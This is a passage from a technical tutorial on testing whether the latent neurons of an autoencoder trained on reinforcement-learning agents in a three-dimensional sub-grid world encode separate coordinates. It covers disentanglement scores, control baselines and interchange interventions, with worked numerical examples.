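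Separating the coordinates also requires that the encoder not pack several of them into one neuron, for example as x + 12y. Poulsen Nautrup et al. report that this packing does not happen when there are enough states, but they do not explain why.

The noise penalty described earlier does not clearly prevent packing. Suppose all positions are equally common and a decoder can read a value as long as the noise is a quarter of the gap between neighbouring values. A neuron that stores x takes 12 evenly spaced values, with a standard deviation of 3.45 gaps. The noise relative to this spread is σ = 0.25/3.45 = 0.072, and the penalty −log σ is 2.625. Separate neurons for x and y have a total penalty of 5.25. A single neuron that stores x + 12y takes 144 values, with a standard deviation of 41.6 gaps, so σ is 0.006 and the penalty is 5.11, slightly less than for separate neurons.

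A larger grid would raise both penalties by almost the same amount, so the penalty does not explain why packing should disappear when there are many states. A more likely reason is that packed values are hard to learn. The cells (11, 7) and (0, 8) have the neighbouring values 95 and 96, but they lie at opposite ends of the x-axis, and the first agent must decrease x in one and increase it in the other. A little noise is enough to make the agent confuse the two cells. With separate neurons, a small error in x usually moves the agent only to an adjacent cell, where the return is similar. If this explanation is right, the prediction of separate neurons depends on how networks learn as well as on the optimal policy.

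### When several policies are optimal

The first agent has 120 shortest paths from (3, 4), one for each ordering of its three x-steps and seven y-steps. The table of useful moves covers all of them, but a trained agent may follow only some.

Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy that finishes all y-steps before starting any x-steps. While y is below 11, the agent favours only the step up in y, and the return for every x-step is 0 in the training data. The decoder should therefore output the same returns at (3, 8) and (9, 8), since both cells are six steps from the goal and have the same favoured move. If the third agent likewise finishes its z-steps first, whether x is above or below 6 matters only when y = 11 or z = 6. At the other 84 per cent of positions, both agents' returns depend on x only through |x − 6|. A latent neuron might then respond almost identically at x = 3 and x =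 9 without missing anything the returns depend on.

An optimal policy can depend on the unneeded coordinate. The first agent might take its y-steps first when z is below 6 and its x-steps first otherwise. All its paths would still be as short as possible, but its favoured moves would depend on z, so the first decoder would need z as well as x and y to predict them. The shortest-path argument therefore rules out z only if the agent's choice among equally good moves does not depend on it.

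Whether an agent keeps equally good moves depends on its learning method. The agents in the experiment estimate a value h for each action and choose actions with higher values more often.

Poulsen Nautrup et al. write this rule as π(a|o) = exp(βh(o, a)) / Σ exp(βh(o, a′)),

where o is the observation, the sum runs over all actions a′, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with high values. Equal values give equal probabilities, so an agent with perfect estimates would keep both moves. Suppose its estimates for two equally good moves differ by Δ and the other four moves have almost no probability. The move with the lower estimate stays above the threshold of 1/6 only if βΔ is less than log 5, or about 1.6. If β were 100, an error of 0.02 would be enough to remove a perfectly good move from the data.

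### Optimal and trained agents

Poulsen Nautrup et al. expect a trained agent to choose optimally, so predicting its behaviour would be equivalent to predicting the optimal solution. Convergence to an optimal policy has been proven only for a simpler version of their learning method, which stores a separate table entry for each observation and action. The proof covers certain Markov decision processes and assumes that the agent can interact with them infinitely often. The agents in the experiment were neural networks with finite training, and the published sub-grid results do not include the agents' path lengths.

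Path length is the easiest thing to check when repeating the experiment. The shortest path from a random starting position averages 8.5 steps for the first and second agents and 6 for the third. An investigator can run each agent from all 1,728 positions and compare its paths with the shortest ones. The success rate is a much weaker test because the limit is 400 steps, so an agent that wandered for 50 steps on average could still find its reward almost every time.

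Path length does not show how an agent chooses among equally good moves, so the investigator should also inspect its policy. Each agent has six probabilities at each position, or 10,368 in total, which is few enough to examine them all. At every position, the investigator compares the moves the agent favours with the useful ones. If a useful move is not among those favoured, the agent has a preferred order. If the agent favours a move along an unneeded axis, it leaves its plane. For the first agent, the investigator should also compare the probabilities at the twelve positions that share the same x and y. If they vary with z, there may be a good reason to give z to the decoder.

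The most direct check is to repeat the derivation for the trained agent. The investigator estimates the return for every position and favoured move, then groups the positions that the decoder does not need to distinguish. Estimates from a finite number of runs will rarely be equal, so the grouping requires a tolerance, such as treating returns within 0.01 of each other as the same. The investigator can then compare the latent neurons with these groups and with those derived from the optimal policy. If the neurons match only the trained agent's groups, the encoder has learned its task and the mismatch comes from the agent. If they match neither set, the problem probably lies in the encoder's training or in the analysis.

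Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, also started from learned policies. Their algorithm uses statistical methods to find features that are irrelevant to optimal behaviour, so that an agent can ignore them in similar environments. Such methods are useful when an environment is too large to examine state by state.

### Writing down the hypothesis

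A hypothesis should name the features and the transformations that still count as a match. The tasks do not determine which latent neuron stores which coordinate, so any assignment must be acceptable. They do not fix the scale either, as in the particle example, and even a code that scrambles the order of the twelve values of x keeps all the information. Only two of the 479,001,600 possible orders rise or fall steadily from x = 0 to x = 11, so an investigator who expects a steady curve is also predicting that the network will learn a smooth code. A straight line is an even stronger prediction, and the published codes for x and z were non-linear.

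When a decoder always uses several features together, the hypothesis has to allow mixtures of them. Poulsen Nautrup et al. give an example from quantum physics, a system of two qubits (the simplest quantum systems, each with two basic states). Describing the state of one qubit takes three numbers, and describing the state of the pair takes 15. Two decoders predicted measurements on one qubit each, and a third predicted joint measurements on both. The network began with 75 latent neurons and kept 15. Each single-qubit decoder used its own three neurons, and the third decoder used all 15. Theory predicted the number of neurons and their division between the decoders. But the neurons for a single qubit stored combinations of its three standard components instead of one component each, because no task required the network to separate them.

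An investigator can put these points together in a written hypothesis before recording any latent neurons:

1. **Describe the environment.** Include the numbering of the coordinates, the starting positions, the discount factor and what happens at a wall. If the coordinates ran from 1 to 12 instead of 0 to 11, y could exceed 11 and the first agent would have nine classes of useful moves instead of six.
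2. **List every optimal action in every state.** A single optimal policy hides the alternatives that another agent might learn.
3. **State what each decoder must predict.** This might be an action, the returns of favoured actions, the result of a sequence or the full observation. Include any additional decoder used to stabilise training.
4. **Group the states.** For each decoder, put two states in the same group if its correct answers are the same in both. Then combine the groups of all the decoders to find which states the encoder must distinguish.
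5. **Choose features and test whether each is needed.** A decoder needs some information about a feature if two states that differ only in that feature have different answers. The first agent's useful moves differ at (3, 8) and (7, 8), so its decoder needs some information about x. Checking further pairs shows how much it needs.
6. **Assign the features to the decoders.** Include what should be absent, such as z for the first decoder.
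7. **Define a match.** For the sub-grid world, this could be one neuron for each coordinate, in any order, with a different value for each of the twelve positions. State separately whether the curve should also be steady or straight.
8. **Name the alternatives that would count against the hypothesis.** These include x + y, the distance d₁, the folded value |x − 6|, a three-level step around x = 6 and the packed value x + 12y. Choose sweeps that can tell them apart. A sweep from x = 0 to x = 6, for instance, cannot distinguish x from |x − 6|.
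9. **Check the trained agents.** If they differ from the optimum in a way that changes the groups, revise the hypothesis before looking at the latent neurons, and keep both versions.

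## Recording and scoring the responses

After writing down the hypothesis, the investigator runs the encoder on chosen positions and records the latent neurons' activations. Poulsen Nautrup et al. did this with two sweeps of the sub-grid world. In each sweep, they varied the agent's position along two axes, held the third coordinate at 6, and plotted each latent neuron's activation as a surface over the 144 positions.

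### Results in the sub-grid world

Three neurons passed the global filter. Each responded to one coordinate and stayed constant when the others changed. The plots also show the filters' noise levels over training, so readers can see which decoders receive each neuron.

| Latent neuron | Responds to | Decoders that receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | y | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | z | 2 and 3 |

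The shortest-path argument predicts this division, including the absence of z for the first decoder. The noise levels were measured separately from the sweeps, so they are independent evidence for the division.

The 2022 journal version is better evidence than the 2020 preprint by Poulsen Nautrup et al. because its networks had more latent neurons available. The preprint's network had exactly three, so it could not have used a fourth, while the 2022 network had eight and could have kept a different number. The two-qubit network had 20 latent neurons in the preprint and 75 in the journal version, and kept 15 both times.

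The codes for x and z were non-linear. Poulsen Nautrup et al. connect this with the positions of the goals, which are at 6 on the x and z axes but at 11, the end of the axis, on y. They suggest that the shape of a code may carry information about a hidden reward function. The explanation fits, but they offered it after seeing the curves, and the codes of two neurons could also differ in shape by chance. Moving the goals and retraining would test it. If the first and third agents both had their goals at x = 3, the code for x should change shape around 3, while the code for z should still reflect a goal at 6.

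### Positions that the sweeps miss

Two different planes through 6 share a line of 12 positions. Together they cover 276 (144 + 144 − 12) of the 1,728 positions, or 16 per cent. A neuron could behave differently on the rest.

Suppose one sweep holds z at 6 and the other holds x at 6. Then x and z never vary together. A neuron with the value x + c(x − 6)(z − 6), where c is any constant, equals x everywhere on the first plane and stays at 6 everywhere on the second, exactly as a neuron for x would. A third sweep with y held at 6 would expose it. But even all three planes, which cover 397 positions, cannot expose a neuron with the value

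x + c(x − 6)(y − 6)(z − 6).

On any plane where one coordinate is fixed at 6, one of the three brackets is zero, so the neuron appears to encode only x. Elsewhere, its value can be very different from x. With c = 0.1, its value at x = 0 ranges from −21.6 at (0, 0, 0) to 18 at (0, 11, 0), and x accounts for only 41 per cent of its variance over the whole grid.

That neuron is contrived, but the earlier example of agents that finish their y- and z-steps before starting their x-steps gives a more realistic reason to avoid holding coordinates only at 6. For those agents, which side of the goal x is on matters only when y = 11 or z = 6. In a sweep at z = 6, a neuron would therefore separate x = 3 from x = 9, even if it treated the two almost alike at most other positions.

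In an environment this small, the investigator can simply run the encoder on all 1,728 positions. To test a neuron for x, one sorts the recorded values into twelve groups of 144, one group for each value of x. A neuron that depends on x alone has the same value throughout each group. The following ratio measures how close it comes:

η² = (variance of the twelve group averages) / (variance of all 1,728 values).

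The ratio is 1 for a neuron that varies only with x, whatever the shape of its curve, and 0.41 for the contrived neuron above. Differences within a group are harmless if they are much smaller than the filter's noise. The investigator should therefore record the neurons before the filter adds its noise and use the noise level as the tolerance for these differences.

In larger environments the positions cannot all be listed, but sampling them at random is still safer than sampling a few planes. In the sub-grid world, 1,331 of the 1,728 positions have no coordinate equal to 6. A single random position therefore has a 77 per cent chance of being one where the contrived neuron differs from x, whereas sweeps through 6 never include such a position.

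### Scoring one neuron against one feature

Plots leave the judgement to the eye. A score makes the comparison repeatable, but each score measures only one kind of match.

The simplest is the linear R². The investigator fits a straight line that predicts the feature f from the neuron's value and compares the errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)².

Here f̂ᵢ is the prediction for position i and f̄ is the average of the feature. R² is 1 if the line fits perfectly and 0 if it predicts no better than f̄. With a single neuron, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation. R² misses any nonlinear part of a relationship.

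Mutual information drops the straight line. It is the number of bits by which knowing the neuron's value h reduces uncertainty about the feature:

I(h; f) = H(f) − H(f | h), with H(f) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f).

If the twelve values of x are equally common, H(x) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, and no neuron can carry more information than that about x.

The two scores can differ widely, as they do for a neuron that stores (x − 6)². As x runs from 0 to 11, the neuron takes the values 36, 25, 16, 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. These values fall and then rise, so a straight line fits them badly and R² is only 0.10. Yet 36 identifies x = 0, 0 identifies x = 6, and every other value leaves just two candidates. That leaves one bit of uncertainty at ten of the twelve positions, an average of 0.83 bits, so the neuron carries 2.75 of the 3.58 bits.

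| What the neuron stores | Linear R² with x | Mutual information with x (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| (x − 6)³ | 0.83 | 3.58 |
| A scrambled order (the remainder of 5x divided by 12) | 0.05 | 3.58 |
| (x − 6)² | 0.10 | 2.75 |
| Only whether x is below, at or above 6 | 0.81 | 1.33 |

The two scores rank the neurons in the last two rows in opposite orders, and neither ranking shows which neuron is better. The step neuron's response omits most of the information about x, but it does indicate which way the first agent should move along the x-axis. The squared neuron's response carries twice as many bits but doesn't indicate that direction. Mutual information weights all bits equally, including those that no decoder needs, so a neuron can score high and still be insufficient for the task.

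Mutual information also does not account for how precisely a decoder would have to read a neuron. Suppose a neuron stores x + 0.001z. Every combination of x and z produces a different value, so an exact calculation gives the full 3.58 bits about z as well as 3.58 bits about x. But a decoder that receives the neuron's value through a noisy filter could not recover z from the third decimal place. The investigator therefore has to round the values or add the filter's noise before calculating mutual information, and the result depends on this choice.

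### Scoring the whole latent layer

The hypothesis for the sub-grid world is that, across all the neurons, each coordinate has its own neuron and each neuron in use stores only one coordinate. Researchers who study disentanglement, the separation of features into different units, have developed scores that measure this.

The mutual information gap (MIG) asks whether one neuron stands out for each feature. In the form used in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), it is

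MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ (I₁ⱼ − I₂ⱼ) / H(fⱼ),

where K is the number of features, and I₁ⱼ and I₂ⱼ are the largest and second-largest amounts of information that any neuron carries about feature j. The gap closes when two neurons hold the same information. It does not close when one neuron holds two features. The packed neuron x + 12y identifies both x and y exactly, and if no other neuron carries anything about either, both gaps are as wide as possible. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for robots, therefore reports MIG together with modularity, which looks at each neuron in turn. Modularity is 1 for a neuron that is informative about exactly one feature and 0 for a neuron that is equally informative about all of them.

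In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores, calculated in four steps, to replace visual inspection, which they described as the standard method at the time.

1. For each feature j, train a model to predict it from all the latent neurons. The model must also supply a number Rᵢⱼ for how important neuron i was to the prediction.
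2. **Disentanglement.** For each neuron, divide its importances by their total, so that Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ. The neuron's score is Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the neuron matters for one feature only and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score is an average weighted by each neuron's share of the total importance, so unused neurons hardly count.
3. **Completeness.** Do the same for each feature across the L neurons, with logarithms to base L. The score Cⱼ is 1 if a single neuron supplies the whole prediction and 0 if all neurons contribute equally. The overall score is the plain average.
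4. **Informativeness.** Measure the prediction error for each feature. Despite the name, a lower number is better.

If three neurons store x + y, x − y and z, predicting either x or y requires both of the first two. Each of those two therefore splits its importance evenly between two features and has a disentanglement of 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37. The neuron for z scores 1, and the three average 0.58. The following table gives the scores for several codes from earlier sections, assuming a flexible prediction model, importances that add up to 1 for each feature, and an even split between neurons that contribute equally. The error is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for always guessing the average.

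| Latent neurons | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Error for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y, x − y, z | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| x + 12y, z, one unused | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| x, x again, y, z | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| (x − 6)², y, z | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

With any one of the four scores alone, at least one wrong code would appear perfect. MIG and completeness do not detect the packed neuron, disentanglement does not detect the duplicate, and only the error clearly shows that the squared neuron has lost which side of the goal x lies on. An investigator who reports all four can tell these five cases apart.

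A low score can come from the data rather than a fault in the network. Eastwood and Williams point out that if the data depend on a linear combination of features whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, no method can recover those features except up to an arbitrary rotation. Disentanglement and completeness are then meaningless, but informativeness is still valid. The single-qubit neurons described earlier are a related case.

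The scores also depend on the prediction model in step 1. Eastwood and Williams used lasso, a linear model that penalises large weights, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Their data were 200,000 computer-drawn images of a teapot that differed in two viewing angles and three colour values. They compared four ways of compressing an image into ten numbers: principal component analysis (PCA, a linear method), a variational autoencoder (VAE), a stricter VAE called β-VAE, and InfoGAN, which learns its code while training a network to generate images.

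| Method | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has the lowest error with lasso, but both autoencoders beat it with the forest, although the latent values are the same in both cases. The autoencoders hold more information about the features, but in a curved form that a linear model cannot extract. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of the framework, concludes that informativeness is accurate only if the prediction model has enough capacity to extract everything the code contains, and it adds a separate measure of how easily a model can do so. Later papers often use a third kind of model, such as the gradient-boosted trees that *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of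 Disentangled Representations* (2020) fits to 10,000 training points and evaluates on 5,000 test points. A disentanglement score of 0.8 may therefore mean different things in different papers. In the sub-grid world, where the codes are curved, a linear model would understate how much information the neurons hold.

### Evaluations of the scores

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compares several types of autoencoder on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, with three training runs for each type. DIP-VAE-II had the highest Eastwood and Williams score, at 0.867, while β-VAE had the highest MIG, at 0.169. The standard autoencoder scored 0.669 on the Eastwood and Williams measure and 0.035 on MIG. Three runs are few, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between two scores for the same networks. MIG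 seems to be much stricter on these images.

Comparing trained networks cannot establish which score is right, because nobody knows how well the networks separated the features. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing artificial encoders with known properties, so they could attribute any wrong score to the measure itself. They concentrated on three measures: linear R² from all neurons together, disentanglement, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC pairs each feature with a different neuron so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages them. An investigator does something similar when matching plots to coordinates by eye.

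MCC failed in several ways that matter here, including a score of 0.83 for an encoder that output only random numbers, with half as many neurons as samples. This happens because the best of many accidental correlations is usually fairly high. Joshi and colleagues show that the accidental score grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), for m neurons and n samples, and they call MCC unreliable once m/n reaches about 0.1. For eight latent neurons, the accidental score could reach about 0.6 on a sweep along one axis, which has only 12 positions, but only about 0.05 on all 1,728 positions.

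An encoder that kept one feature and dropped the rest also scored a perfect 1.0 on MCC, because MCC averages only over the pairs it can form. The paper gives two different accounts of the disentanglement score in this situation. In one, the score is perfect with nine of ten features missing, and in the other it declines steadily. Either way, the investigator should check separately that every expected feature is present.

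Extra neurons inflate the disentanglement score. For an encoder that mixed all the features, the score rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many neurons as features to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the features were no less mixed. It therefore makes sense to remove the five blocked neurons from the published sub-grid network before scoring it.

Correlated features can also make MCC misleading. As the correlation between features grew, mixed encoders scored almost as well as separated ones, with values up to 0.97. The three coordinates are independent if the investigator uses every position once, but may not be in positions recorded from agents on their way to a goal, because several coordinates may approach their goal values together. This is another reason to score the full grid instead of recorded journeys.

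The choice of features can also lower a score unfairly. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Only two can vary freely, because resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance. An encoder that stores temperature and current has therefore lost no information, but none of the scores accounts for this when a missing quantity depends on two others. The same would happen in the sub-grid world if the list of expected features contained x, y, z and also the distance d₁. A network with perfect neurons for the three coordinates could lose points for having no neuron for d₁, even though d₁ can be calculated from x and y.

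R² was the most robust of the three. It stayed near zero for random encoders and did not change with the correlation between features, though it fell sharply in one test where the extra neurons were non-linear copies. But it gives the same score whether the neurons encode x and y or x + y and x − y, so it cannot test whether separate neurons encode the features. Joshi and colleagues did not study features with discrete values or encoders that add noise, and the sub-grid network has both, so their thresholds are only a guide for it.

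### Untrained networks

The obvious baseline for a score is the same network's score before training, because any match found there cannot be due to learning.

In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to lift an object out of a tray with a simulated robot arm. Some agents received raw camera images, while others received a short code for each image from an autoencoder trained beforehand on 10,000 images collected with random actions. When the object was always in the same place, the agents with the short codes succeeded almost every time after 10,000 episodes, compared with about 20 per cent of the time for those with raw images.

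The researchers then recorded the 64 outputs of the last shared layer in each policy network during three successful episodes, reduced them to three dimensions with principal component analysis, and coloured each point by the reward at that step. In both trained networks, situations with similar rewards lay close together. An untrained network with random weights showed a similar degree of order when it received the short codes, but not when it received raw images. They repeated the test on untrained networks with four ways of drawing the random weights, and the order appeared each time.

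The order must therefore have come from the input code, and the random weights did not destroy it. The evidence is a set of coloured plots with no numerical score, so "similar" is a visual judgement. Still, anyone who had looked only at the trained network with short codes would probably have concluded that training created the structure, when it was there from the start.

The same mistake is possible in the sub-grid world, because its encoder receives the agent's position, which already specifies the three features. Suppose the position enters as three numbers and each latent neuron of an untrained encoder is a random weighted sum of them. Three such neurons almost always determine x, y and z exactly, so a linear model that uses all three has an R² of 1 before the encoder is trained. A high R² from the whole layer is therefore not evidence that the encoder has learned anything here.

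If the weights come from a normal distribution, a single random neuron has an average R² of one third with x and about a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.95. The chance that three random neurons each exceed 0.95 with a different coordinate is 6 × 0.025³, or roughly 1 in 10,000. An untrained network of this kind would therefore reproduce the published finding that the layer contains the coordinates, but almost never the finding that each coordinate has its own neuron. A real encoder has several non-linear layers, so an investigator should measure the baseline on many untrained copies instead of relying on this calculation.

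### Shuffled and relabelled features

A small sample can also produce a score by chance, even when the network is fine. To measure this, the investigator randomly shuffles the values of x against the recorded neuron values and recalculates the score. Any score that remains is due to chance. This matters most for mutual information, because it cannot be negative and accidental patterns always push it up. If the neuron's values are sorted into 12 bins, chance adds about 0.05 bits on the full grid but more than half a bit on a single plane of 144 positions, which is a noticeable part of 3.58 bits.

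Another control tests the probe, the small model trained to predict a feature from the activations. The investigator gives each of the twelve values of x a random label from 0 to 11 and uses the same label wherever that value occurs. The labels have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect a network to store them as a quantity. A flexible probe, such as a decision tree with twelve end points, can still predict them perfectly from a neuron for x. If the probe predicts the random labels as well as it predicts x, its success shows only that the twelve values are distinguishable, not how the neuron orders them.

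A linear probe cannot adapt in this way. Its R² with a neuron that stores x, averaged over all possible relabellings, is 1/11, or about 0.09. The neuron for (x − 6)² had an R² of 0.10, barely above that average, even though it carries three quarters of the information about x. Using both a linear and a flexible probe on the true and random labels shows separately whether the information is present and whether it is in a simple form.

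### Several runs and held-out positions

A single network can match the hypothesis by chance. Poulsen Nautrup et al. show one sub-grid network in the preprint and one in the journal version, and neither reports how many networks failed to separate the coordinates. Someone repeating the work should fix the settings first, then train the network from at least ten different starting points and report every score. Even if all ten matched, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

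The last control tests the network on positions it has never encountered. Eastwood and Williams removed certain combinations from their training images, roughly all red teapots seen from above, and then tested the codes on those images. With the forest, the average error rose from 0.09 to 0.15 for the standard autoencoder and from 0.13 to 0.31 for InfoGAN. Most of InfoGAN's increase came from the red value, where the error rose from 0.14 to 0.63. InfoGAN had scored higher than the autoencoder on disentanglement for familiar combinations, so a good score there did not ensure that the code would generalize to new ones.

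A similar test for the sub-grid world would train the encoder and its decoders without a block of positions, such as the 27 where x, y and z are all above 8. Leaving out scattered single positions would make the test too easy, since each would have close neighbours in the training data. The network would still encounter every value of every coordinate outside the block. If it stores the coordinates separately, the 27 new positions should fall on the curves formed by the other 1,701.

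## Testing whether the network uses the feature

A neuron can encode a feature perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a small example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Their network adds three digits, i, j and k, and its middle layer has three units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, respectively. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero.

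For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. An investigator who expected the network to add the first two digits and then the third would find exactly i + j in the first unit and exactly k in the third. But changing the first unit from 3 to 100 leaves the output at 6, because the network does not compute its answer from these quantities.

The sub-grid network could contain such neurons too. The encoder might compute x in one of the five neurons that the global filter blocks. An investigator records the neurons before the filter adds its noise, so a sweep would show that neuron responding cleanly to x even though no decoder receives its value.

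### What the filter readings add

The original method already provides some evidence that the network uses the feature, since its filter readings match the expected division of x, y and z among the decoders.

The noise a filter adds to a neuron limits how much a decoder can learn from it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, measured relative to the neuron's normal spread, the decoder can receive at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits. At log σ = −3 the limit is 4.3 bits, more than the 3.58 bits needed to tell twelve positions apart. At log σ = 0 it is half a bit, and at log σ = 1 it is 0.09 bits. A log σ well above zero is therefore strong evidence that the decoder does not use the neuron, but with a value near zero the decoder could still be getting a small amount of information from it.

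A low reading is evidence that the decoder does use the neuron. Let E be the decoder's prediction error and w the weight of the noise term, so that training minimises E − w log σ. The noise stops growing when

dE / d(log σ) = w,

which is the point where a little more noise would cost as much in prediction error as it saved in the noise term. If the decoder ignored the neuron, the left side would be zero and the noise would keep growing. A filter that has settled at a low noise level therefore shows that disturbing this neuron makes the decoder's answers worse. The autoencoder cannot explain such a reading, because the filter in front of decoder 1 affects only decoder 1.

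This argument works only if training has converged. Before then, a filter may be open only because training has not yet closed it. Poulsen Nautrup et al. plot the readings during training, so readers can check whether the lines have levelled off.

The readings do not show what information a decoder takes from a neuron. Decoder 1 might use the neuron for x to work out the distance to the goal but get the direction wrong. Its filter would still be open, because noise would still increase the decoder's error. The condition is also about the average error over the training data, so it gives no information about any particular position.

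### Clamping, adding noise and swapping

An intervention changes a neuron directly without changing the observation. Poulsen Nautrup et al. report no interventions on their trained network, so the outcomes below are predictions for someone repeating the experiment. These predictions are based on the assumptions that neuron 1 stores x, that each agent keeps all its equally good moves, and that γ is 0.9. The agent is at (3, 8, 9), where all three agents are six steps from their goals, so each useful move has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

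**Clamping** holds a neuron at one value for every observation. If the investigator clamps neuron 1 at its value for x = 6, decoder 1 should assign a return only to the step up in y, as if the agent had already reached the right column. That return should be 0.81, because the goal would then be three steps away. Decoder 3 should assign a return only to the step down in z, and decoder 2 should not change. The average activation is a poor choice for a clamp because the average of x, 5.5, is not a position in the grid, so a strange answer might come from the unfamiliar value.

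**Adding noise** to a neuron shows how precisely a decoder depends on it. Based on the optimal policy, noise in neuron 1 should do the most harm close to x = 6. The step up in x has a return of 0.73 at (5, 8) but 0 at (6, 8), because the agent is already in the right column there. At (1, 8), the same one-cell error changes the return only from 0.48 to 0.53.

The trained filters already add noise, which the investigator can use as a ready-made experiment. The noise is random and independent of the position, so if decoder 1's errors rise and fall with it, the neuron must be causing them.

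**Swapping** replaces a neuron's value with the value it takes in another state. To replace x = 3 by x = 9, the investigator takes four steps:

1. Run the network at (3, 8, 9) and record the returns from all three decoders.
2. Run the encoder at (9, 8, 9) and record neuron 1.
3. Return to (3, 8, 9), put the recorded value into neuron 1, and leave all the other neurons as they were.
4. Run the decoders and compare their answers with the prediction.

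| | Moves with a return of 0.59 before the swap | Moves with a return of 0.59 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder 1 | Up in x, up in y | Down in x, up in y |
| Decoder 2 | Up in y, down in z | Up in y, down in z |
| Decoder 3 | Up in x, down in z | Down in x, down in z |

All other moves should have a return of 0. Decoder 1 should now favour moving down in x over moving up, although moving up in y remains just as good. Decoder 3 must change as well, because its agent also needs x.

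If the sweeps have already shown that each neuron depends on a single coordinate, this result follows without a swap. The swap would produce exactly the latent values of (9, 8, 9), and the decoders receive only the latent neurons, so their outputs must match those at that position. A decoder that is correct at both positions must be using neuron 1, because nothing else in its input differs. The swap is still useful for finding small departures from this separation, such as a trace of x in neuron 2 or in a blocked neuron. It is essential in networks without a narrow layer, where a feature can reach the output along several paths.

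The investigator should also take the new value from positions that differ in y and z. The neuron in an earlier example, with value x + 0.1(x − 6)(y − 6)(z − 6), looks like a neuron for x whenever x, y or z is 6. But its value is 10.8 at (9, 8, 9) and 16.2 at (9, 2, 0), so swapping in these two values would give different answers even though x is 9 in both cases.

### Predicting every swap

A known optimal policy gives the correct answer for every swap except those that put an agent on its own goal, where it has no next move to predict. To find the answer, the investigator works out the new position and looks up the useful moves and their returns. Each of the 1,728 positions allows 11 other values for each of the three coordinates, which makes 57,024 swaps in total. Without a known solution, an investigator could see that a swap changed the output but not whether the change was correct.

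The predictions can also distinguish a neuron that represents x from the alternatives in the written hypothesis. In the table below, the agent starts at (3, 8, 9), and the source position differs from that position only in x.

| What neuron 1 stores | Decoder 1 after the swap to x = 9 | Decoder 1 after the swap to x = 5 | Decoder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Down in x replaces up in x | Same moves, return rises to 0.73 | No change |
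| The distance \|x − 6\| | No change | Return rises | No change |
| Only whether x is below, at or above 6 | Down in x replaces up in x | No change | No change |
| x + y, with x − y in neuron 2 | Answers as if the agent were on its goal | Same moves, return rises to 0.73 | Changes both times |

In the last row, the swap to x = 9 sets neuron 1 to 9 + 8 = 17, while neuron 2 stays at 3 − 8 = −5. These values represent x = 6 and y = 11, which is the first agent's goal. The swap to x = 5 produces the values for (4, 9), which has the same useful moves and the same distance to the goal as (5, 8). Decoder 1 would therefore pass that test even though neuron 1 mixes two coordinates. Only decoder 2 would reveal the mixing, because its output should not depend on x. An investigator who tested only the decoders whose outputs should change could miss the mixing.

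The predictions must match the policy the agent learned. For an agent that always finishes its y-steps first, (3, 8) and (9, 8) have the same returns, so the swap should leave decoder 1's output unchanged. A swap to x = 5 should still raise the return to 0.73, which would show that the decoder uses x.

Some swaps are too easy to pass because they don't change which moves are useful. At y = 8, 50 of the 132 swaps between different values of x stay on the same side of the goal. If the investigator scored only the list of useful moves, decoder 1 could be right in those 50 cases, or 38 per cent of the time, without using neuron 1. Scoring the returns as well prevents this in most cases, because the return changes with distance from the goal.

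A correct formula can replace the optimal policy. In the charged-particle experiment, the third neuron roughly stored the product of the two charges. Charges of 0.2 and 0.9 have the same product as charges of 0.6 and 0.3, so swapping this neuron's value between these cases should make little difference to decoders 3 and 4, even though both charges differ.

Swaps are harder to interpret when features are correlated. In the sub-grid world, every combination of x, y and z is a real position. But if heavy particles in the training data always had large charges, a swap could combine a heavy particle's mass with a light particle's charge. The decoder might then give a wrong answer only because it had never been trained on such a combination.

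### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues turned the swap into a general method for comparing a network with an algorithm. The investigator writes the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from the others, and assigns each variable to a place in the network. The investigator then makes the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in the model and in the network, and checks whether their outputs agree.

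Their introductory example is again a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two digits, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing the 3 with 9 in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 when the investigator copies the activation that supposedly holds S from the second run into the first. The tiny network from the start of this section would fail this test because it would still output 6.

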